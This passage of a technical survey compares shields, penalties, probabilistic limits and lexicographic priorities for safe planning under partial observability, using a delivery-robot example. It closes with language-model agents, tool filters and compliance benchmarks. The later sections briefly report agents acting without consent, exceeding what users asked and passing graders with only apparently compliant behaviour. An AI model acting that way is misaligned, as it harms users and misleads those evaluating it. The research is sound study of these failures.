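The shield improved results only slightly in Evade, because it seldom blocked a useful move. In Refuel, the rover needs some luck with its movements to reach the goal before its energy runs out. The shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise be stranded, so it may need several attempts. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one risked being stranded and often got there in under 13 steps. The unshielded rover's advantage disappeared as episodes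 became longer.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu repeated the comparison in 2025 on four of these tasks, with shields computed in parts, and again reported higher rewards with a shield. They also acknowledge that a learner may rationally accept a small risk to avoid a long detour, which is the delivery robot's situation. Neither study varied the size of the penalties, so neither shows how well a carefully chosen penalty would have worked.

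### Planning with a shield

In 2023, Sheng and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of the POMCP planner. The planner earned 1,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each bad rock it sampled. Under this scoring, the unshielded planner should break the rules often, since driving into an obstacle raises its score whenever doing so saves more than five steps.

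The table gives average returns over ten runs. The shields are those computed room by room, the only ones available for all nine problems.

| Problem and grid size | No shield: return | No shield: unsafe states per run | Shield on the next action only: return | Shield on simulated futures too: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 978.9 | 1.0 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 972.0 | 2.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
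| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 974.0 | 1.9 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 861.4 | 20.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 741.9 | 40.0 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | −199.0 | 192.1 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

A shield that also covered the simulated futures raised the return in six problems and lowered it in three. The largest gain was in the 12 × 12 version of Refuel, where the unshielded robot apparently ran out of energy early in every run and then sat idle, losing a point per step. The shield kept the robot near the refuelling stations, and it reached its destination.

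A shield that checked only the next action lowered the return in eight of the nine problems, sometimes severely. The planner kept choosing moves based on futures in which it broke the rule, and the shield then prevented those futures. The preference and the set of safe actions were the same in both versions, so the difference of about 1,180 points in the largest Refuel problem comes from planning as if the rule did not exist, rather than from complying with it.

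With ten runs per entry, differences of ten or twenty points mean little. A run that misses the goal loses 1,000 points, so the 540.4 in the last row probably means about half the runs failed.

The shield can also be stricter than the preference requires. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for teams of agents that must reach targets without colliding. The more cautious shield left trained agents hardly able to move, so they did only slightly better than agents moving at random. With the other shield, trained agents reached many targets and still had no collisions.

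### A limit against a range of penalties

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest test of the two approaches under partial observability. It compares two versions of BetaZero, an existing planner that combines simulated futures with a neural network. The original version receives a penalty for failures, while the new one receives no penalty but must keep its estimated probability of failure below a limit. Both versions used the same network and search settings.

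In the main comparison, an agent on a line has to stop near the origin but sees its position clearly only near a light some distance away. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure. Moss and colleagues ran BetaZero with failure penalties from 10 to 1,000 (the usual value is 100) and ran their own planner with a 1% limit on failure. Their planner failed in one of 100 episodes and had a better combination of failures and returns than BetaZero did across the range of penalties.

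As with the planner of Jamgochian and colleagues, this gain must come from how the planner searches and learns, because exact planning could not have produced it. One failure in 100 episodes is weak evidence that the failure rate is 1%. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a one in five chance of failing at most once in 100 episodes.

The same study contains a warning about hard limits. The planner adjusts its limit as it searches, loosening it when the action just tried looks riskier than the limit allows and otherwise tightening it by a much smaller amount. It never lets the limit fall so low that no action qualifies. Moss and colleagues trained a second version with a fixed limit.

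| Task | Limit on failures | Failures with the adjusted limit | Failures with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the origin | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide without leaks | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The fixed limit led to far more failures than the adjusted one, even though it looks stricter. It applied to the planner's estimate of the risk, which was poor early in training. When every action seemed too risky, the selection rule scored them all zero and could not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. A hard constraint on an estimate does not guarantee that the real risk stays within the limit. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted version has no firm guarantee either.

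Results from fully observed tasks agree with those of the shielding experiments. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded learner stayed safe throughout training and came close to the highest possible reward in four of the test environments. Two learners that treated safety as a limit on expected cost seemed to learn the limit, but neither optimised the reward in every environment. The shielded learner took longest where the direct route was dangerous and it had to find another, but it never needed more than 100,000 steps.

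### When no policy complies, or two preferences clash

If building work closes the detour, the robot can't both deliver the parcel and be certain of disturbing nobody. If both are hard constraints, no policy satisfies them. The planner may be able to prove this and report it, which is useful to the user. But if the planner runs out of time before finding a compliant policy, that doesn't prove that none exists.

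A reach-avoid shield reveals the problem before the robot moves, because the starting belief lies outside the winning region. Separate shields for separate preferences reveal such problems less reliably. Suppose the original detour is open but passes a nursery, and a second preference forbids that too. The bedroom's shield allows the detour and the nursery's shield allows the route through the bedroom, so neither shield alone blocks both routes. Together they allow the robot only to listen at the door. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu combine their local shields in this way. They prove that no allowed action leads to a forbidden state, but this is trivially true if no action is left. A designer can detect the conflict in advance by computing one shield for both sets of forbidden states.

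A rule list in the style of Bramblett and Srivastava always gives the agent an action, because the agent follows the first rule that applies. Two preferences that conflict at some belief therefore never cause an error, and the agent ignores the one lower in the list.

Penalties also always produce a policy, so the user may not notice the trade-off, as happened with the penalty for late deliveries. The planner of Moss and colleagues has a similar weakness because it loosens a limit that it cannot meet. Reporting the expected violations of each preference separately, next to the total, remedies both problems.

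### A strict order of priorities

A user who knows which preference matters more can rank them instead of weighting them. The planner first finds the policies that do best on the most important objective. Among those it keeps the ones that do best on the second, and so on down the list. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the next. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it with a tolerance εᵢ for each objective Jᵢ. Starting from the set of all policies, Π₀, step i keeps

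Πᵢ = { π in Πᵢ₋₁ : (highest Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ }

With a tolerance of zero, each step keeps only the best policies. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use thresholds instead of tolerances and treat all values beyond the threshold as equally good. An instruction such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest possible" sets a tolerance, while "within 30 minutes" sets a threshold.

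Ranking disturbances above late deliveries resolves the earlier conflict in favor of the original 8-minute detour. The robot takes the detour no matter how heavily anyone would have weighted lateness, so every delivery misses the 5-minute deadline. With a threshold of 6% on disturbances, listening first is good enough on the first objective, and the robot then chooses it on the second because only 38% of deliveries are late.

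The order also produces a definite policy when the detour is closed and the two aims are incompatible.

| Order of priorities | Policy | Parcels delivered | Runs with a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, then no disturbance | Always enter | 100% | 30% |
| No disturbance, then delivery | Stay outside | 0% | 0% |
| Disturbance in at most 6% of runs, then delivery | Listen, enter if quiet, otherwise give up | 62% | 6% |

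A user who sincerely ranked the aims in that order may still find both of the first two rows unacceptable, because most people who say one thing matters more than another don't mean it matters infinitely more.

When full compliance is possible, ranking the preference first leads to the same policies as a hard constraint. When it isn't possible, ranking the preference first can sacrifice much more of the user's other goals. Suppose one route takes 8 minutes and disturbs someone in 0.2% of runs, while another takes 80 minutes and disturbs someone in 0.1%. A robot that ranks avoiding disturbances first always takes the longer route. This adds 72 minutes to each delivery and prevents one disturbance per thousand deliveries, which amounts to 50 extra days of driving for each disturbance prevented. Under partial observability, such small differences in risk are common and exact ties are rare, so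 the lower-ranked objectives may hardly ever affect the choice. With a threshold of 0.5%, the robot would take the 8-minute route, but the user would have to supply that number, which a strict ranking doesn't require.

Thresholds also make the problem harder to solve. Whether a slow route still meets a 30-minute threshold depends on how much time the agent has already used, so the value of an action no longer depends only on the current state, and the Bellman equation fails, as it did for the rover with a limit on expected damage. Tercan and Prabhu found that versions of Q-learning, a standard method based on that equation, did badly in a common type of task, where the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the path taken. Their own method, which they tested on fully observed tasks, adjusts the policy directly. Each adjustment aims to improve the most important objective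 that is still below its threshold without making more important ones worse.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that under a strict order of objectives without thresholds, a fully observed MDP has a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. This is not generally true with limits on expected costs. The paper also gives a condition under which no single reward can represent the user's order. When the robot could listen for free as often as it liked, no penalty weight made it take the 8-minute detour, but ranking disturbances first does.

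For objectives with thresholds, Tercan and Prabhu also describe a reduction to problems with ordinary limits:

1. Solve the problem with only the most important threshold as a limit.
2. Add the next threshold in the order and solve again.
3. Stop when no policy can meet all the limits so far.

The planner then keeps the limits it could meet and gets as close as possible to the one it could not. With K objectives, this requires solving up to K constrained problems, or fewer with a binary search, since adding a limit never makes an impossible problem possible. The user also learns the first preference the planner could not meet.

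## When the model, the belief or the stated preference is wrong

Suppose hearing accuracy is 80% in the delivery robot's model, but dust on the microphone has lowered the true figure to 70%. The robot now hears "quiet" outside 30% of occupied rooms instead of 20%. After "quiet" it still calculates a 9.7% chance of an occupant, although the real chance is 15.5% (0.09 / 0.58). Any method that lets it enter after "quiet" then causes a disturbance in 9% of runs instead of 6%.

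| Method | What the robot does | Runs with a disturbance | What it would do if it knew the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rule: enter only below 10% | Listens, enters if quiet | 9% | Detour: 8 minutes |
| Penalty of 30 minutes per disturbance | Listens, enters if quiet | 9% | Detour: 8 minutes |
| Disturbances in at most 6% of runs | Listens, enters if quiet | 9% | Listens first in two deliveries out of three, otherwise detour: 6.35 minutes |
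| Shield | Detour | 0% | Detour: 8 minutes |

How much this matters depends on what the user asked for. The user who set the 6% limit gets 50% more disturbances than they allowed. Under the belief rule, every logged decision still appears compliant, so an auditor who trusts the model will find nothing wrong. Under the penalty, the expected total is 5.52 + 0.09 × 30 = 8.22 minutes, against 8 for the detour, so the mistake leaves the user 0.22 minutes worse off by their own exchange rate.

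If people report disturbances, a robot can correct a breach of the limit by raising its multiplier after each report, as in the design of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. It would then take the detour more often until the long-run rate returned to 6%. An operator who only counted reports would need more than 400 deliveries to have an 80% chance of telling a 9% rate from a 6% rate.

The dust makes no difference because the shield depends on which sounds the robot can hear, not on how often it hears them. In the variant with a camera, a similar fault slows deliveries, but the robot still disturbs nobody. If the camera recognises an empty room in 70% of checks instead of 80%, the average delivery takes 6.06 minutes instead of 5.64.

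### A possibility missing from the model

The shield lets the robot enter after "clear" because, in the model, the camera never shows "clear" while someone is inside. Suppose a person asleep under a thick blanket can look like an unmade bed, so that the camera shows "clear" in 5% of checks of an occupied room. The shield still lets the robot enter after "clear", and the robot disturbs someone in 1.5% of runs.

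The other methods do no better with the same model. The calculated probability of an occupant after "clear" is exactly zero, which passes any threshold, and even a penalty of a million minutes adds nothing to the expected total. Later evidence cannot correct the belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a likelihood, and the old probability is zero. Even if the robot heard snoring through the door, the probability would stay at zero, since the model allows for some noise from empty rooms.

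The error is exposed only when an observation has zero probability under the model in every state the belief still allows, because the update then divides by zero. Chattopadhayay and Halder's belief module logs such events for an operator. They call this a diagnostic rather than a safeguard, which is fair, since the delivery robot may well have already disturbed someone in bed when it receives its first impossible observation.

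Adding the missing possibility to the model would fix the shield, even with the wrong rate. But the designer has to think of the possibility first, and data alone cannot show that the list of possibilities is complete. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a confidence interval cannot prove a transition is absent, however many trials pass without it. By the formula they use, if 300 checks of an occupied room produce no false "clear", the false "clear" rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

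A common workaround is to assume that anything that can happen has some minimum probability. If that minimum were 5%, a false "clear" that can happen would have less than a 1% chance of never appearing in 90 checks. The assumption is hard to defend for rare events, which are the ones a designer is most likely to overlook.

### How far a sensor may drift

A designer who suspects an error but cannot measure it can ask how large it would have to be to matter. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, answer this for a fixed policy with a finite memory. They look for the largest δ such that the policy still performs acceptably when every observation probability may be wrong by up to δ:

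1. Calculate the policy's value under the assumed probabilities.
2. Choose a δ, and find the probabilities within that distance that make the value lowest.
3. If the loss is acceptable, try a larger δ, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the search interval each time.

This works because a larger δ can only make the worst case worse. One version of the problem keeps the sensor's error the same throughout, while the other allows it to change with the history. The second version is more pessimistic but quicker to compute, and took about half an hour on a rock-sampling problem with 16,385 states.

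The tolerance varies greatly between problems. In the tiger problem, a shift of only 0.0149 can reduce the agent's value by 25%. A fall in hearing accuracy from 85% to 83.5% is a shift of about this size. For an agent that waits for a lead of two reports, this fall raises the chance of opening the wrong door from 3.0% to 3.8%, and the wrong door gives 110 less reward than the right one. In a rock-sampling problem on a 5 × 5 grid, a 25% loss takes a shift of 0.7063, and even the largest possible shift reduces value by only 35%.

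These results cover hidden states, but most of them concern reward rather than compliance. The method works with any expected total, though, so a designer can use it to count violations. If the delivery robot listens and enters after "quiet", a shift of δ adds at most 0.3 × δ to its violation rate, so a user who would tolerate 9% can accept an error of 10 percentage points. Kraske and colleagues similarly compare two policies for a factory that inspects parts, one designed for a 99% accurate machine and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each policy passes roughly one bad part in a hundred if the machine is as accurate as assumed, but the second tolerates much larger measurement errors.

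The delivery robot could become more robust in the same way if it could listen twice, with independent errors, and entered only after two "quiet" reports. At 80% accuracy, it would disturb someone in 1.2% of runs and take 6.86 minutes on average, compared with 5.28 for listening once. If the dusty microphone were only 70% accurate, the robot would disturb someone in 2.7% of runs, and the real chance of an occupant at entry would be 7.3%, still within the 10% rule.

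Kraske and colleagues assume that an observation with probability zero in the model never occurs in reality, so their analysis would not detect that the camera model leaves out false "clear" readings.

### Planning for a set of models

Another approach is to list the models that could be true and find a policy that does acceptably under all of them. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, compute a policy with the best worst-case reward over a finite set of POMDPs, such as models from experts who disagree. Suppose the delivery robot has a penalty of 30 minutes and its hearing could be 70% or 80% accurate. Listening first has a total of 8.22 minutes in the worse case and the detour always takes 8, so the robot takes the detour. If its hearing is in fact 80% accurate, the detour's total is 0.92 minutes higher than that of listening first. The method handles hidden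 states, but its worst-case guarantee applies to the reward, so it protects compliance only to the extent that the reward includes it.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* protects compliance more directly. The designer collects labelled examples of sensor readings in each state and uses them to calculate a confidence interval for each observation probability. At run time, the shield tracks a range of beliefs that contains every belief consistent with those intervals. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the range.

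Suppose the designer tests the robot's hearing 100 times outside an occupied room and 100 times outside an empty one, and it is right 80 times in each. The 95% intervals put the chance of an occupant after "quiet" between 5.9% and 15.0%. A shield that required this chance to be below 10% under every belief in that range would keep the robot out. To let it in, the designer would have to show that the robot wrongly hears "quiet" outside an occupied room no more than 20.7% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, this takes about 11,000 trials with someone in the room, even if the error rate for empty rooms is already known exactly. It takes so many because the 10% threshold is almost the same as the belief after "quiet". At a threshold of 16%, the original 200 trials would be enough.

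This method can also handle the missing false "clear". If 300 checks of an occupied room never produce "clear", the interval for the false "clear" rate still runs from zero to 1.2%. If the camera's other error rate is as assumed, the chance that the room is occupied after a "clear" is then at most 0.65%. The robot may enter under a rule that tolerates a 10% risk, but not under one that tolerates no risk.

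However, the guarantee assumes that the transitions are exactly right, and the intervals describe the sensor as it was during testing. If dust settles on the microphone later, the true rates may fall outside those intervals. Calculating the range of beliefs also takes a lot of computation, so the version with a guarantee worked only on smaller models. A version based on sampling needs less computation and handled larger models, but it lacks the guarantee.

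Hamel-De le Court and colleagues design shields that allow for errors in the transition probabilities but assume that the agent observes the state. They treat planning as a game in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from ranges learned from data. The shield tracks how much probability of a violation is still allowed, and permits only choices that stay within that limit whatever the opponent picks. Every policy that follows the shield meets the safety requirement if the learned ranges contain the true probabilities.

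In tests on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, these shields met the required safety level. Shields built from the best single estimate of each probability often missed it when there was little data. However, the robust shields earned less reward with small samples, and with the smallest samples the designers sometimes could not construct one. The tests measured safety over only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment.

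| Work | Covers hidden states? | What may be wrong | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraske and colleagues | Yes | Observation probabilities, but not which observations are possible | Expected value of a given policy |
| *Multi-Environment POMDPs* | Yes | Transitions, observations or rewards, within a finite list of models | Worst-case reward |
| *Interval POMDP Shielding* | Yes | Observation probabilities | A minimum probability that each permitted action is safe |
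| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | No | Transition probabilities | A minimum probability of meeting a safety requirement |

### When the preference itself is wrong

Even a perfect model can't correct an instruction that omits an exception. Suppose the user told the robot never to enter the bedroom while someone is inside. One night the parcel is an inhaler for someone having an asthma attack at the other end of the house. The user would let the robot wake the person in the bedroom, but the shield still sends it on the 8-minute detour.

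A penalty can allow this exception. If the objective has a penalty of 120 per disturbance and 100 per minute of delay in delivering medicine, saving 6 minutes avoids a penalty of 600, so the robot enters even if it is certain that someone is asleep. The robot makes the exception only because the designer had already given medicine a higher penalty for delay. If the penalty were 1 per minute for every parcel, the robot would take the detour even when carrying the inhaler. Penalties therefore help with unforeseen combinations of stakes only when those stakes are already in the objective.

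They also make exceptions that the user would reject. If the sender of a birthday card can mark it "urgent" and so raise the penalty for delay to 100 per minute, the robot will wake someone for the card too.

An advantage of a hard rule is that its mistakes are easier to find than a penalty's. When a rule blocks the robot, an engineer can identify which one, and the user can amend it. When a penalty allows an exception the user doesn't want, the robot appears to be behaving normally, and the user may not notice until after many deliveries. The people a hard rule protects can also rely on it without knowing what else the robot has to do that day.

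A defender of penalties can reply that nobody can list every exception in advance, and that an omission may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. If a missing exception delays an inhaler, amending the rule afterwards is too late for that patient. This is a strong reason against absolute rules where delay can be dangerous, but a weaker one where the worst result is a late parcel.

Asking the user avoids some errors of both kinds. Suppose a request takes 1 minute and the user permits entry with probability q. Including the request, the delivery takes 4 minutes with permission and 10 without, or 10 − 6q on average, so asking is faster than taking the 9-minute detour immediately if q is above one sixth. A robot that uses this calculation to decide when to ask needs an estimate of q, and it has no reason to raise that estimate for an emergency that its model does not contain. A rule to ask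 whenever the prohibition blocks the fastest route needs no estimate and leaves the user to recognise the emergency.

Asking only works if the user is awake and reachable, though, and someone who receives ten requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Asking also doesn't prevent harms that neither the rules nor the objective covers. For example, a robot that has no rule or penalty for driving through wet paint will not ask before doing so.

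### Language-model agents and what a checker can see

A language-model agent uses tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks for a user. It usually has neither an explicit belief nor a model of its environment, so a designer cannot compare a probability with a threshold, compute a shield from the belief's support or predict violations from the model's transitions. The designer has only a record of messages, tool calls and results.

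Software can check some preferences against that record, such as "never email anyone outside the company", "check the customer's identity before changing the address" and "do not spend more than £100". In its instructions for writing policies, *LatentRiskBench* (2026) requires each policy to state a single prohibition in terms of observable evidence, such as actions, recipients and authorization state. An auditor then judges each proposed action using the user's intent, the steps so far and the policies.

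Other preferences depend on facts outside the record, such as whether the person typing owns the account, or whether a user who wrote "fine, go ahead" understood that the files would be permanently deleted. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a typical consent rule, which requires a web agent to ask for explicit confirmation before any sensitive or irreversible action. A program can check whether the agent asked and the user said yes, but not whether the user understood the question. The recorded "yes" is an observation and consent is the hidden state, so an agent can follow a rule about the record and still violate the preference, as with the rule about the robot's belief.

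Developers can also use a preference as a training reward. A grader scores the agent's behaviour on practice tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This makes the agent tend to comply but does not guarantee it. The model samples its text from a probability distribution, so training can make a forbidden action rare without making it impossible. The practice tasks also cover only some of the situations the agent will meet, and the grader may reward behaviour that only looks compliant. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note a similar limitation in safe-learning methods that convert a limit into a penalty. These methods often work well but cannot prove that the agent is safe at any given time.

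A filter between the model and its tools can give a guarantee about visible actions. If the filter refuses every deletion without a recorded confirmation, no unconfirmed deletion takes place, whatever the model generates, as long as the agent has no other way to delete files. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) tests a filter that checks each action against rules about permissions, budgets and approvals. In the test workload, the filter stopped more unsafe events but also blocked more harmless actions, added delay and lowered task completion by 3.8 percentage points.

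### Completing the task and keeping the rules

A benchmark that scores only completion rewards an agent for ignoring preferences, and one that scores only compliance rewards an agent for doing nothing. *Completion under policy* combines the two. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives the formula

CuP = (1 / N) · Σᵢ Cᵢ · Pᵢ

where N is the number of tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is 1 if it complies with the policies during that task and 0 otherwise.

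The measure comes from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which has 375 office tasks and 3,057 policy templates. The agents completed up to 34% of the tasks, but fewer than two-thirds of those successes also complied with the policies. Acting without consent and doing more than the user asked made up 70% of the violations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports lower figures for the same benchmark, with 24.3% of tasks completed and 15.0% completed within policy, but a similar share of successes broke a policy. All the agents used GPT-4o, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

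According to the instructions reproduced in *SkillHarness* (2026), the benchmark also ranks its policies, with the organisation's rules first, the user's preferences second and rules derived from the task last. A user's preference binds the agent only where it doesn't conflict with the organisation's rules.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives more detailed results for current systems. Its 555 tasks involve company databases of customer records and transactions. The paper describes each task as a POMDP because the agent sees the conversation and the results of its tool calls, but not the whole database or the customer's private instructions. A second language model plays the customer. Each task has its own list of checks, which may cover the agent's actions and their order, its replies and the final state of the database. Some tasks also prohibit the agent from using certain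 tools, using another customer's identifiers or changing protected records. An attempt to use a forbidden tool counts as a violation even if the tool rejects it. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check.

The sixteen systems tested succeeded in 64.3% to 83.6% of tasks. Results on tasks with prohibitions show why compliance and completion need separate scores.

| Result on tasks with prohibitions | Share of attempts |
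|---|---|
| Kept every prohibition and passed all other checks | 66.8% |
| Kept every prohibition but failed another check | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 8.8% |

On tasks without prohibitions, the success rate was 82.1%. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap of about 15 points does not show how much complying with prohibitions lowers the success rate. To measure that, Banerjee and colleagues would have to run the same tasks with and without the prohibitions.

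Success also varied between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, averaged 85.5% success over three rounds but completed only 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds. For four systems, grading only the replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, the agent passed the checks on its reply, actions and order of actions, but it had processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the database check caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

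Most of the rules in this benchmark protect the company or other customers, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent will respect a preference its own user mentions in passing.

### Giving a language model an explicit belief

The belief module of Chattopadhayay and Halder (September 2026) supplies the probabilities that belief rules need. The module keeps these probabilities outside the language model, so an engineer can log or audit them, or add a filter that blocks any action the user's threshold forbids. The module doesn't block actions itself, so without such a filter the language model can still ignore the probabilities.

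In the tiger problem, the agent with the module opened the right door in 38 of 40 runs. Two other agents, one that saw only the latest sound report and one that kept a written summary of its beliefs in ordinary language, each did so in 32 runs. Both opened a door after a single report. The agent with the module listened 1.45 more times than they did on average, close to the 1.7 extra times for a policy that waits until one side leads by two reports.

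The second task, an attack on a simulated computer network with 64 hidden states, gave no clear result. The agent with the written summary had the highest average return, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the agent with the module, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The abstract claims better returns in both tasks, which is more than these numbers support. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the test was small, using GPT-4o and only three of the seven agents they had planned to compare.

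An engineer can write down the complete POMDP that the module needs when the problem is two doors and a tiger. For a customer-service agent, the hidden state includes what the customer wants and has understood, and nobody has reliable figures for how often a person who has not really consented will type "yes". If an engineer guesses those figures, the agent can compute a belief for a rule to use, but that belief may be wrong in the same way as the belief of the robot with the dusty microphone.
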